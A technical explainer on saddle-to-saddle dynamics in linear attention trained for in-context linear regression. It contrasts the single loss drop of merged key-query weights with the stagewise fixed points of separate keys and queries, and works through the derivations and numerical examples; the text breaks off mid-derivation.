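# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and stagewise learning in linear attention

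## Background: linear attention, regression from examples in the prompt, and saddles

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a neural network's training loss stays almost flat for a long time, falls quickly, then flattens again at a lower level, and this repeats until the network has learned its task. During each flat stretch, the weights pass close to a saddle point, where the gradient of the loss is zero but nearby points have lower loss.

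Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Linear attention is attention without the softmax, and theorists study it because they can work out much of its training by hand. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025), Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained a layer of linear attention to do regression from examples in its prompt. The loss fell in a single drop when they trained the key and query weight matrices as one merged matrix, and in a series of drops when they trained the two separately.

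### The regression task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Ott (2025) notes in *Context Collapse* that this ability blurs the usual boundary between training a model and using it. Linear regression is a standard test case because the right answer has a simple formula.

A prompt holds N labeled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and one query x_q without a label. Each x is a vector of D numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, the token covariance. Each prompt has its own task vector w, drawn from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), which sets every label as yₙ = wᵀxₙ, without noise. The correct answer for the query is y_q = wᵀx_q. The prompt does not contain w, so the model has to infer the answer from the pairs, and memorizing any particular task vector does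 not help because w changes with each prompt. For instance, if D = 2 and w = (2, −1), the input (1, 0) has label 2 and the input (0, 1) has label −1. These two pairs are enough to determine that the query (3, 1) should have label 5.

The model receives the prompt as a matrix with one column per token and a zero in the place of the missing label:

```
X  =  |  x₁   x₂   …   x_N   x_q  |
      |  y₁   y₂   …   y_N    0   |
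```

### The attention layer

An attention layer mixes information between the columns of X. It multiplies each column by three trainable matrices and so obtains three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second token should count for the first. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for a token is the sum of all the values under these weights. One set of three matrices makes up a head. A layer with H heads runs them side by side and adds up the results. With Vᵢ, Kᵢ and Qᵢ for the value, key and query matrices of head i, and ρ for a fixed scaling factor, the layer computes

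```
with softmax:     X + Σᵢ Vᵢ X softmax( Xᵀ Kᵢᵀ Qᵢ X / ρ )
without softmax:  X + Σᵢ (1/N) Vᵢ X Xᵀ Kᵢᵀ Qᵢ X
```

The second line is linear attention, with ρ equal to N. The name is a little misleading, because X appears three times in the product, which makes the output a cubic function of the prompt. With this simplification, the prompt enters through the product X Xᵀ, which is a sum over tokens. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier work by Ahn and colleagues, in which linear attention reproduced key optimization properties of practical transformers.

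### How the prediction reduces to one short formula

The prediction ŷ_q is the bottom right entry of the output, where the prompt had a zero, so the leading X adds nothing to it. The only weights that affect this entry are the last row of each Vᵢ and the first D columns of each KᵢᵀQᵢ. The other column has no effect because the last column of X is x_q followed by a zero. We write the last row of Vᵢ as (cᵢᵀ, vᵢ), where cᵢ is a vector and vᵢ is a scalar called the value weight. We write the first D columns of KᵢᵀQᵢ as a square block Uᵢ with a row gᵢᵀ beneath it.

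The factor in the middle also splits into blocks:

```
(1/N) X Xᵀ  =  |  Λ̂ + x_q x_qᵀ/N    β            |
               |  βᵀ                 mean of yₙ²  |

β = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ xₙ          Λ̂ = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ xₙᵀ
```

Here β is the average of label times input over the prompt, and Λ̂ is the covariance of the inputs as measured in that one prompt. The query adds nothing to β because its label slot holds a zero. Multiplying the three pieces together gives four terms per head:

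```
ŷ_q = Σᵢ ( cᵢᵀ(Λ̂ + x_q x_qᵀ/N)Uᵢ + vᵢ βᵀUᵢ + cᵢᵀβ gᵢᵀ + vᵢ (mean of yₙ²) gᵢᵀ ) x_q
```

If the blocks cᵢ and gᵢ are zero, three of the four terms vanish and what remains is

```
ŷ_q = Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀ Uᵢ x_q
```

Zhang and colleagues start these blocks at zero, as several earlier papers did, because the model can reach its lowest possible loss without them. They then prove that gradient training keeps the blocks at zero. When cᵢ and gᵢ are zero, replacing the task vector w with −w flips the signs of the labels, β, the prediction and the prediction error. The sensitivity of the prediction to cᵢ is (Λ̂ + x_q x_qᵀ/N)Uᵢx_q, which does not involve w. The sensitivity to gᵢ contains the mean of yₙ², which is the same for w and −w. The gradient is the average of error times sensitivity, so the contributions of w and −w cancel because the two are equally likely. The proof covers blocks that start at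 exactly zero and a loss averaged over the whole task distribution. It does not establish that blocks with small random starting values would shrink to zero.

Everything that follows turns on how one writes the matrix Uᵢ. In the merged key-query parameterization Uᵢ is itself the trainable object. In the separate parameterization it is a product, and training acts on the factors:

```
Uᵢ = Σᵣ kᵢ,ᵣ qᵢ,ᵣᵀ ,   r = 1, …, R
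```

The vectors k and q come from the rows of the key and query matrices, respectively. (Each row of the key matrix has one further entry, which multiplies the label. By the same argument, this entry also stays at zero if it starts there.) The rank R is the number of pairs of k and q in a head, and practical transformers usually have RH = D. With enough heads, the merged and separate versions can express the same predictions, because in both the layer computes βᵀMx_q for some D × D matrix M = Σᵢ vᵢUᵢ. However, a merged head multiplies two trainable quantities (vᵢ and Uᵢ), while a separate head of rank one multiplies three (vᵢ, kᵢ and qᵢ).

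### Least squares and principal component regression

Since yₙ = wᵀxₙ, the average β equals Λ̂w. Ordinary least squares on the N pairs therefore recovers the task vector as Λ̂⁻¹β and predicts βᵀΛ̂⁻¹x_q for the query. The short formula for the attention layer has the same form, with M in place of Λ̂⁻¹. But M's weights are the same for all prompts, whereas Λ̂ varies. When prompts are long, Λ̂ is close to the token covariance Λ, so setting M = Λ⁻¹ makes the layer closely approximate least squares.

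Principal component regression is a cruder method. It first finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and then does least squares with those directions alone. Statisticians use it when the remaining directions vary so little that estimates along them are unreliable. Let Λ have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … with eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …. The layer performs the method with m components, again approximately and for long prompts, if

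```
M = Σ_{d ≤ m} (1/λ_d) e_d e_dᵀ
```

Its prediction is then wᵀ applied to the part of x_q that lies along the first m eigenvectors, and its mean squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that predicts zero for every query has an error of 1. The error falls to 0.6 with one component, 0.3 with two and 0.1 with three. With all four components, the method is least squares.

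### Gradient flow and saddles in an example with two weights

Training lowers the average squared error L = E(y_q − ŷ_q)² by gradient descent, a long run of small steps down the slope of the loss. In the limit of a very small learning rate the steps merge into a continuous motion, the gradient flow. For a vector θ of all the weights it reads

```
τ dθ/dt = −½ ∂L/∂θ
```

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so that gradient flow started exactly there never leaves. It may be a minimum. It is a saddle if the loss can still fall in some direction.

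The smallest model with a saddle of the kind that matters here has two weights, a and b, and the task of making their product equal to a number s > 0. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved it on the way to a theory of larger networks. The loss is (s − ab)², and the gradient flow is

```
τ da/dt = b (s − ab)        τ db/dt = a (s − ab)
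```

The fixed points are the curve ab = s, where the loss is zero, and the origin a = b = 0, where each weight has no gradient because the other is zero. The origin is a saddle because moving away from it along a = b lowers the loss, while moving along a = −b raises it. Near the origin, the sum a + b grows like e^(st/τ) and the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st/τ). A small random initialization almost always has a nonzero a + b, so it eventually escapes. The escape is slow at first because a + b grows in proportion to its own size, which starts near zero.

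The quantity a² − b² does not change during the flow. Two weights that start out small therefore stay nearly equal in size, and Saxe and colleagues take a = b. The product u = ab then follows an equation with an explicit solution, in which u₀ is the starting value of u:

```
τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀ )
```

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Suppose s = 1, τ = 1, and both weights start at 0.001, so that u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The product takes 5.8 units of time to reach a tenth of its target and another 2.2 to reach nine tenths, so the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop. If u₀ is 10⁻¹² instead, the plateau lasts 12.7 units, but the climb from one tenth to nine tenths still takes 2.2. The length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀, while the shape of the drop stays the same.

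If a model instead has a single weight m that must equal s, its gradient flow is τ dm/dt = s − m, and m approaches s exponentially from the start, with no plateau. Both models can represent the same numbers, so the saddle comes from writing the number as a product.

Several plateaus appear when there are several numbers to fit, each with its own pair of weights. Suppose the targets are 1 and 0.5, and the product of each pair starts at one millionth. The first product reaches half its target at time 6.9 and the second at time 13.1. The total loss starts at 1.25, falls to about 0.25, pauses, and then falls to zero. During the pause, the weights are close to a second saddle, with the first product near its target and the second pair still near zero. The pause is short at this starting size. The first product reaches nine tenths of its target at time 8.0, and the second reaches one tenth of its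 target at time 10.9. If both products start at one trillionth, the gap between these two times is almost ten units. Small initialization, meaning starting weights close to zero, therefore makes the stages easier to distinguish.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe and colleagues used the example to describe networks that multiply their input by two or more successive trainable matrices, without a nonlinearity between them. Such a network can only compute a linear map, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply one another. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with the modes,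 each mode follows the two-weight equations independently. The time to learn a mode is then proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithm, and the network learns the strongest modes first.

The exact solution requires that special alignment. When the starting weights are unaligned, the modes compete, but Saxe and colleagues showed in simulations that the sigmoid curves remain a good approximation if those weights are small and random. A network with tanh nonlinearities followed similar curves on the same data, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. They also drew on an older result that the two-layer linear network has saddles but no local minima worse than the global one, so training cannot get trapped in a bad minimum.

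Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) named the "saddle-to-saddle" training regime in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They dropped the special alignment, started from random weights and let the size of those weights go to zero. They conjectured that gradient flow then visits a sequence of saddles at which the network computes linear maps of increasing rank, as if fitting the data first with one hidden unit, then with two, and so on. They proved the first step, from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank one, which occurs with probability one in networks of two or three weight matrices, and with probability at least one half in deeper ones, provided the strongest mode is unique. The later steps are harder to prove because the direction from which training arrives at the second saddle can't be chosen, and training might arrive from a direction that prevents it from escaping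 along the expected path.

Depth also changes how long the first plateau lasts. For starting weights of scale α, Jacot and colleagues find that escaping it takes time of order log(1/α) with two matrices and 1/α with three. With three factors, the saddle at zero is flatter because both the first and second derivatives of the loss vanish there. An attention head with separate rank-one key and query is also a product of three factors.

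*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) proves the full sequence of saddles in a simpler model, a two-layer network in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. In the limit of vanishing initialization, the training path becomes a series of jumps between saddles, and an explicit algorithm computes each saddle and jump time. There is less evidence for nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the escape from the first saddle and refers to experiments in which deep networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity went through several plateaus. It also observes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks worked by reducing them to linear ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a common account for many architectures,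 including linear attention. They prove that any fixed point of a narrow network reappears as a fixed point of a wider one, which explains where all the saddles come from. Their argument that training moves from one saddle to the next is partly heuristic.

### Rich and lazy training

None of this happens if the weights start out large enough. Suppose the two-weight model with s = 1 starts at a = 10 and b = 0. The product is again zero, but b now has a strong gradient because a multiplies it. The error starts shrinking immediately, at a rate of about 100 per unit of time, and training ends with b near 0.1 and a at 10.0005. Both weights grew a thousandfold from the small start, but here a barely changes, so the model behaves as if it were the linear function 10b.

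Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term lazy training for when a model behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They showed that scale causes this behavior, which others had linked to very wide networks. Training becomes lazy in almost any model if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and its initial output is kept near zero. Convergence is fast and easy to analyze, but the convolutional networks they tested on image recognition performed worse in this regime. In the opposite regime, called rich training, the weights move far and the network builds new internal features. Loss falls exponentially in lazy training, while rich training produces the sigmoid drops and the bias toward simple solutions.

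For deep linear networks, Jacot and colleagues located the boundary between lazy training and training that starts near a saddle. They set the variance of the random starting weights to n^(−γ), where n is the width of the hidden layers. As n grows, a network with γ below 1 (the lazy regime) starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, while a network with γ above 1 starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. The two regimes can lead to very different solutions. In one experiment, networks had to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. Lazy networks returned matrices of almost full rank, and their predictions for the missing entries were no better than zeros. Networks that started near the saddle brought the test error close to zero.

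Training depends on the balance between the layers as well as the overall size of the starting weights. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved two-layer linear networks for a family of starting weights that differ in this balance, which is the matrix version of a² − b² in the two-weight model. A marked imbalance can make training lazy even when all the weights are small. As Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out, the initializations used in practice often fall between the lazy and rich regimes. Loss curves in practice often look like a mixture of the exponential and the sigmoid.

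## Merged key and query: an exact solution with a single drop

When key and query are merged and all weights start small, the loss drops only once. Zhang and colleagues explain this by rewriting the layer as a two-layer linear network, so that existing theory of such networks applies. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, that theory gives a formula for the whole training run.

### The cubic feature

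The layer predicts ŷ_q = Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀUᵢx_q. The number βᵀUᵢx_q is a sum over the entries of Uᵢ, each multiplied by the matching entry of the matrix βx_qᵀ. If vec(·) stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector, the prediction becomes

```
z = vec(β x_qᵀ)

ŷ_q = Σᵢ vᵢ vec(Uᵢ)ᵀ z = w₂ᵀ W₁ z
```

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the D² entries of Uᵢ for one head, and the vector w₂ holds the value weights. Together they form a linear network with D² inputs, H hidden units and one output. Its input z is computed from the prompt alone, without trainable weights. For D = 2, z has four entries, which are the products of β₁ and β₂ with the two coordinates of the query. These products are cubic in the numbers in the prompt. Computing z is the only nonlinear step in the layer.

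The equivalence is exact at every setting of the weights, so it holds for any initialization and any optimizer. Zhang and colleagues trained an attention layer with eight heads and the matching linear network on the same data from the same start, and their loss curves agreed. They suggest the equivalence may also explain why, in earlier work, networks without attention failed to learn in context from the raw prompt but succeeded when they also received the products XXᵀ as input.

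### Two sets of fixed points

As before, M = Σᵢ vᵢUᵢ. Let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. The gradient flow is

```
τ dvᵢ/dt = ⟨Uᵢ, G⟩        τ dUᵢ/dt = vᵢ G

G = E( β (y_q − ŷ_q) x_qᵀ ) = Λ² − E(Λ̂²) M Λ

E(Λ̂²) = Λ² + (Λ² + tr(Λ) Λ)/N
```

Here tr(Λ) is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ. G is the D × D matrix of correlations between the remaining error and the cubic feature, and it is the same for every head. The 1/N term appears because the covariance measured in one prompt fluctuates around Λ.

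Training stops if G = 0. Only one M satisfies this condition, and it is the global minimum because the loss is a convex quadratic in M. Many settings of the individual heads add up to this M, so the global minima form a surface in weight space.

If instead all value weights are zero, then M is zero, G equals Λ², and the gradient with respect to each vᵢ vanishes only if ⟨Uᵢ, Λ²⟩ = 0. Zhang and colleagues list only the origin, where the Uᵢ are zero too. Nonzero Uᵢ that satisfy this condition also solve the equations, but these points are saddles too, and the layer predicts zero at all of them.

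So at every fixed point of training, the layer either predicts zero for every query or makes the best predictions it can. No fixed point corresponds to a layer that has learned only some eigenvectors of Λ, so there is no saddle to cause a second plateau.

### Why more heads add no stages

One might expect eight heads to learn eight things, one after another. A conservation law rules this out. For any two heads i and j, the flow equations give v_i v_j and ⟨Uᵢ, Uⱼ⟩ the same rate of change, so their difference stays constant throughout training. With small initialization the difference starts near zero, and therefore

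```
⟨Uᵢ, Uⱼ⟩ ≈ vᵢ vⱼ      for all i and j
```

Setting i = j shows that Uᵢ has the same size as vᵢ. For two different heads, the relation then says that the angle between Uᵢ and Uⱼ is 0 or 180 degrees. All the heads are parallel: Uᵢ = vᵢB, with one shared matrix B of size 1. (The size ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

The whole layer applies M = SB, where S = Σᵢ vᵢ². One head with value weight √S and matrix √S·B would make the same predictions. Once the heads are parallel, their value weights grow by the same factor, so the random initialization determines each head's final share of M. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the matrices of different heads differ only in scale.

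The same conclusion follows from the general theory of saddles. In later work on many architectures, Zhang and colleagues trace the intermediate saddles of a wide network to narrower networks that can't fit the data. A single merged head can represent any M, so any narrower network with at least one head can fit the data. For the same reason, linear networks with a single output don't learn in stages.

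The single drop depends on the label being a scalar. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, also merge key and query, but their labels are vectors, so a trainable matrix replaces the value weight. They assume that the task matrices and the weights share the eigenvectors of the input covariance. Each eigenvector then has its own pair of weights, one from the value matrix and one from the key-query matrix, and each pair follows the two-weight equations of the previous section. The pairs with larger eigenvalues finish learning first, and the loss again has plateaus.

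### The time course for equal variances

Now let Λ be the identity matrix, so that every input direction has variance 1. During the plateau, M is nearly zero, G is nearly the identity, and the flow pulls the shared matrix B toward a multiple of the identity. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. In the two-layer linear networks they analyze, the weights turn toward the right direction early, while they are still too small to affect the loss. They grow enough to lower the loss later, by a factor that increases with the logarithm of 1/(initial weight size).

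Once B equals I/√D, it stays there, because G remains a multiple of the identity. Only the size S still changes. With κ = 1 + (1 + D)/N, it obeys

```
τ dS/dt = 2S (√D − κS)
```

This is the equation for the product of two weights from the previous section, with different constants. If w_init is the starting size of the vector of value weights, the solution is

```
ŷ_q = σ(t) βᵀx_q ,      σ = S/√D

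σ(t) = e^(2√D t/τ) / ( κ (e^(2√D t/τ) − 1) + √D/w_init² )
```

The loss follows by averaging the squared error over w and x_q:

```
L(t) = E tr( (I − σΛ̂)² ) = D (1 − 2σ + κσ²)
```

The formula shows that the layer uses the same method throughout the drop. After alignment, it computes βᵀx_q multiplied by a factor, and training only increases that factor.

When D = 4, N = 31 and w_init = 0.01, κ is 36/31. σ rises from 0.00005 to 1/κ = 0.861, and the loss falls from 4 to 0.556.

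| Time (in units of τ) | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 3.06 |
| 2.44 | 0.431 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.859 | 0.56 |

The factor reaches half its final value at 2.44τ, when the loss has completed three quarters of its total drop. The factor takes 1.10τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. With w_init = 0.001, it reaches the halfway point later, at 3.59τ, but the rise time is the same.

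These times assume that the starting weights are already balanced and aligned. In a random start of the same size, part of the weights lies in directions that shrink instead of growing. Solving the early equations shows that this delays the halfway point by about a third of τ on average, however small w_init is.

### Unequal eigenvalues

For a general token covariance, Zhang and colleagues can still calculate the length of the plateau. While the weights are small, G is close to Λ², B aligns with Λ², and S grows like e^(2‖Λ²‖t/τ). The plateau therefore lasts about

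```
t_plateau ≈ (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w_init)
```

In the example with Λ = I and D = 4, ‖Λ²‖ is 2 and the estimate is 2.30τ, close to the halfway point in the table. With eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same w_init gives 24.5τ. Four equal eigenvalues with the same sum would give 36.8τ. Unequal eigenvalues shorten the wait because the direction with the largest eigenvalue contributes most to the growth of the value weights, which all directions share.

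The dynamics after the escape are harder to analyze because B has to change direction while the loss falls. At the end of the plateau, B is proportional to Λ², so the four eigenvectors in the example have weights in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. For long prompts, the global minimum is Λ⁻¹, where the ratio is 3 : 4 : 6 : 12, so the direction that starts with the smallest weight must end up with the largest. Zhang and colleagues saw this change of direction in the trained weights. Atanasov and colleagues had already found that, in linear networks generally, the learned directions must keep changing while the loss falls if the inputs have unequal variances, which weakens silent alignment.

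No one has a formula for the full time course in this case. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) solves the case of large networks with many outputs, but it too assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variances).

The flow equations nevertheless show why unequal eigenvalues add no stages. The following argument is a derivation from those equations, not a reported experiment. Suppose B has aligned with Λ², so that M has the eigenvectors of Λ. Let m_d be its eigenvalue along e_d, and let the prompts be long, so that the target for m_d is 1/λ_d. Substituting M = SB into the flow equations gives

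```
τ dm_d/dt = S λ_d² (1 − λ_d m_d) + r m_d

S = √(Σ m_d²) ,      r = (1/S) Σ_c m_c λ_c² (1 − λ_c m_c)
```

The first term contains the common size S rather than the size of m_d, so every direction grows slowly while S is tiny. Once the strongest directions have made S large, even a direction with m_d near zero grows at a rate of about Sλ_d². All directions therefore move away from zero together once any head becomes large. If each direction had its own pair of weights, a weak direction would still be close to its tiny starting value at this point, and its growth would be proportional to that value.

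The directions advance at different speeds. At the end of the plateau m_d is proportional to λ_d², so the fraction of the target reached, λ_d m_d, is proportional to λ_d³. For the four eigenvalues in the example, these fractions are in the ratio 64 : 27 : 8 : 1. The weakest direction is still far from its target, but it keeps moving toward it. In a numerical solution of the equation above, the loss takes roughly 13τ to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, about 14τ more to reach 0.1, and about 30τ more to reach 0.05. The curve therefore flattens steadily and never has a second drop. If the eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude, the slow tail may look flat for a while. Its length depends on the eigenvalues, and a smaller initialization does not increase it, although it would increase the time spent near a saddle.

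In simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained merged layers with 32 and 64 input dimensions, eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and prompts of 127 pairs. The loss curves were noisier than in low dimensions, but the loss again dropped once, which fits this account.

### The algorithm at the end of training

At the global minimum, setting G to zero gives the prediction

```
ŷ_q = βᵀ ( Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ) I)/N )⁻¹ x_q
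```

As N grows, the matrix in the middle approaches Λ⁻¹ and the prediction approaches least squares. Zhang and colleagues point out a duality in this result. Training fits a linear regression from the cubic feature z to the query's label across all prompts, and the solution approximately performs a different linear regression inside each prompt.

The approximation is rough for short prompts. Since the labels have no noise, least squares on 31 pairs in four dimensions would recover w exactly. The trained layer still has a loss of 0.556 out of 4, because it must use the same matrix for every prompt while Λ̂ varies. For Λ = I, the remaining share of the loss is (1 + D)/(N + 1 + D). With D = 4, this share falls to one percent at N = 495 pairs.

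The correction also shrinks the predictions, especially along weak directions, because it adds the same amount, tr(Λ)/N, to every eigenvalue. With eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1 and N = 31, the layer applies 90 percent of the least-squares coefficient along the strongest direction and 74 percent along the weakest.

When prompts vary in length, the average of 1/N replaces 1/N in the formula. Short prompts dominate this average, so if all lengths from 1 to 31 are equally common, the layer corrects as strongly as one trained only on prompts with about eight pairs.

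Convergence theorems for deep linear networks imply that training reaches this minimum. Before anyone used the equivalence, a longer proof showed this directly for a single merged head, as Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) also note in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*.

### Models with a fixed value matrix

Several theoretical models simplify the layer further by not training the value matrix. The prediction is then linear in the one remaining matrix, and the saddle disappears. For example, with vᵢ fixed at 1, the second flow equation becomes τ dUᵢ/dt = G. At Uᵢ = 0 the right side is Λ², which is nonzero, so the loss starts to fall immediately.

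*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) relates the two kinds of model. One version trains a single reduced matrix. Another trains the attention weights themselves but holds fixed the weights that read in the labels and read out the answer. When the trained weights start small and equal in size, the second version behaves like the first with its strength γ replaced by w⁵, where w is the weights' common size. Because w⁵ has zero slope at w = 0, the flat start returns.

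Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, use the simplification to solve a problem that the analysis above leaves aside: training on a finite set of prompts. The loss of Zhang and colleagues is an average over the whole distribution of prompts, so it can't show memorization. Bai and Huang set the value matrix to the identity and train one merged head on P prompts, each with its own task vector. If u is the vector of trained weights, the gradient flow is

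```
du/dt = b − A u

u(t) = A⁻¹b + e^(−At) ( u(0) − A⁻¹b )
```

The vector b is the average of label times feature over the P prompts. The matrix A is the average outer product of the feature vector with itself, plus a weight-decay constant on the diagonal, which penalizes large weights. The features are those in z plus a few that involve the mean of yₙ². Along each eigenvector of A, the weights approach their final values exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The solution holds for any finite D, N and P, and gives the training and test errors throughout training for the particular prompts drawn.

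Bai and Huang used either 10 or 100 training prompts, each with 100 pairs and ten input dimensions. The training loss fell steadily in both cases. The test loss also fell throughout training with 100 prompts, but with 10 it rose while the training error approached zero, so the layer was memorizing its prompts. Gradient descent simulations matched the formula in both cases.

The eigenvalues of A help explain the difference. Without the extra features and weight decay, Bai and Huang's model has D² weights. If the number of prompts P is less than D², then D² − P eigenvalues are exactly zero, and training on the data does not change the weights along those directions. As P grows, the gap between test and training error shrinks sharply and the learned matrix comes to resemble the identity, which is the correct solution for their inputs up to a constant factor. They place the boundary roughly where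 this gap is five times the training error, and do not call it a strict phase transition because all sizes in the model are finite.

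## Separate key and query: the fixed points and what the model computes at each

The merged layer has no fixed point between predicting zero and making its best predictions. Splitting each matrix Uᵢ into a key and a query creates many. In the simplest case each head has one key vector kᵢ and one query vector qᵢ, so that Uᵢ = kᵢqᵢᵀ, and the layer predicts

```
ŷ_q = Σᵢ vᵢ (βᵀkᵢ) (qᵢᵀx_q)
```

Head i takes the dot product of its key vector kᵢ with β and of its query vector qᵢ with x_q, then multiplies the two results and its value weight vᵢ together. Zhang and colleagues describe the model, in terms of the cubic feature z from the previous section, as a sum of H three-layer convolutional linear networks. The vector z consists of D blocks, each equal to β times one coordinate of x_q. In each network, the first layer applies the same kᵢ to every block, the second combines the D results using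 qᵢ, and the third multiplies by vᵢ.

### The flow equations

The matrix G, which measures the correlation between the remaining error and the cubic feature, has the same form as before. Only the way the weights respond to it is new:

```
τ dvᵢ/dt = kᵢᵀ G qᵢ
τ dkᵢ/dt = vᵢ G qᵢ
τ dqᵢ/dt = vᵢ Gᵀ kᵢ

G = Λ² − E(Λ̂²) M Λ        M = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢ qᵢᵀ
```

These follow from the chain rule. A merged matrix Uᵢ would move at the rate vᵢG, and the key receives this push only through the query, as vᵢGqᵢ. (In the third equation, the main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper has kqᵀ inside the sum where the transpose requires qkᵀ. Their version for heads of higher rank has the right order.)

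E(Λ̂²) has the same eigenvectors as Λ, and its eigenvalues are λ_d²κ_d, where

```
κ_d = 1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ_d)/N
```

The factor κ_d is close to 1 for long prompts and larger for weak directions. If M also has these eigenvectors, with eigenvalues m_d, then

```
G = Σ_d λ_d² (1 − κ_d λ_d m_d) e_d e_dᵀ
```

Each eigenvector contributes a separate term to G, and the term vanishes when m_d = 1/(λ_dκ_d).

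### Three conditions for a fixed point

For any subset S of the indices 1 to D, we call the eigenvectors with indices in S "learned". Zhang and colleagues show that the weights are at a fixed point if they meet three conditions.

1. The heads add up to the right coefficient on every learned eigenvector and to zero on the others: M = Σ_{d∈S} e_d e_dᵀ/(λ_dκ_d).
2. If vᵢ ≠ 0, both kᵢ and qᵢ are combinations of learned eigenvectors.
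3. If vᵢ = 0, at least one of kᵢ and qᵢ is a combination of learned eigenvectors.

Substituting the first condition into G removes the terms for the learned eigenvectors and leaves the others untouched:

```
G = Σ_{d∉S} λ_d² e_d e_dᵀ
```

The eigenvectors are orthogonal, so this matrix sends any combination of learned eigenvectors to zero. For a head with vᵢ ≠ 0, the second condition therefore gives Gqᵢ = 0 and Gᵀkᵢ = 0, so all three rates are zero. For a head with vᵢ = 0, the key and query rates are zero because they contain vᵢ as a factor. The rate of vᵢ is kᵢᵀGqᵢ, which is zero by the third condition.

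For S = {1} in the example with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and prompts of 31 pairs, the first condition requires M = 2.25 e₁e₁ᵀ. One head can produce this M with a value weight of 1.31 and a key and query both equal to 1.31e₁, while the other heads stay at zero. M is the same if the key doubles and the query halves, or if two heads each contribute part of it. Each subset thus corresponds to a family of weight settings that all compute the same function.

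The third condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose an idle head has vᵢ = 0, kᵢ = e₃ and qᵢ = e₄. Neither vector is learned, but kᵢᵀGqᵢ is still zero because G does not mix eigenvectors. Zhang and colleagues' condition for higher-rank heads covers this case, since it asks only that

```
Σ_{d∉S} λ_d² (kᵢᵀe_d)(e_dᵀqᵢ) = 0
```

when each head has one key and one query. If the idle head had kᵢ = qᵢ = e₃ instead, the sum would be 0.04 and its value weight would start to grow.

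### Counting the fixed points

Each eigenvector's index is either in S or not, so there are 2^D possible sets, and each gives a different matrix M and therefore a different function. With four input dimensions there are 16 functions: one with nothing learned, four with one eigenvector, six with two, four with three, and one with all four. With 32 dimensions there are about 4.3 billion. The merged layer's two functions are the one at zero, where S is empty, and the one at the global minimum, where S contains every index.

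Zhang and colleagues state the total as 2^D, but their proof only verifies that these points are fixed points and does not rule out others. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) repeats the count, with one family of fixed points per subset. For neural networks in general, it is still unknown whether the fixed points inherited from narrower networks are the only ones.

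For this layer, a short calculation from the flow equations settles the matter if the eigenvalues are positive and all different. At any fixed point, a head with vᵢ ≠ 0 must have Gqᵢ = 0 and Gᵀkᵢ = 0, and a head with vᵢ = 0 adds nothing to M. Summing over the heads gives GMᵀ = 0 and MᵀG = 0. Inserting the definition of G turns these into

```
E(Λ̂²)⁻¹ Λ² Mᵀ = M Λ Mᵀ
MᵀΛ = Mᵀ E(Λ̂²) M
```

Both right-hand sides are symmetric matrices, so the left-hand sides must be symmetric too. Let M_cd = e_cᵀMe_d be the entries of M in the eigenvector basis. The symmetry then requires

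```
M_dc = (κ_c/κ_d) M_cd        M_dc = (λ_c/λ_d) M_cd
```

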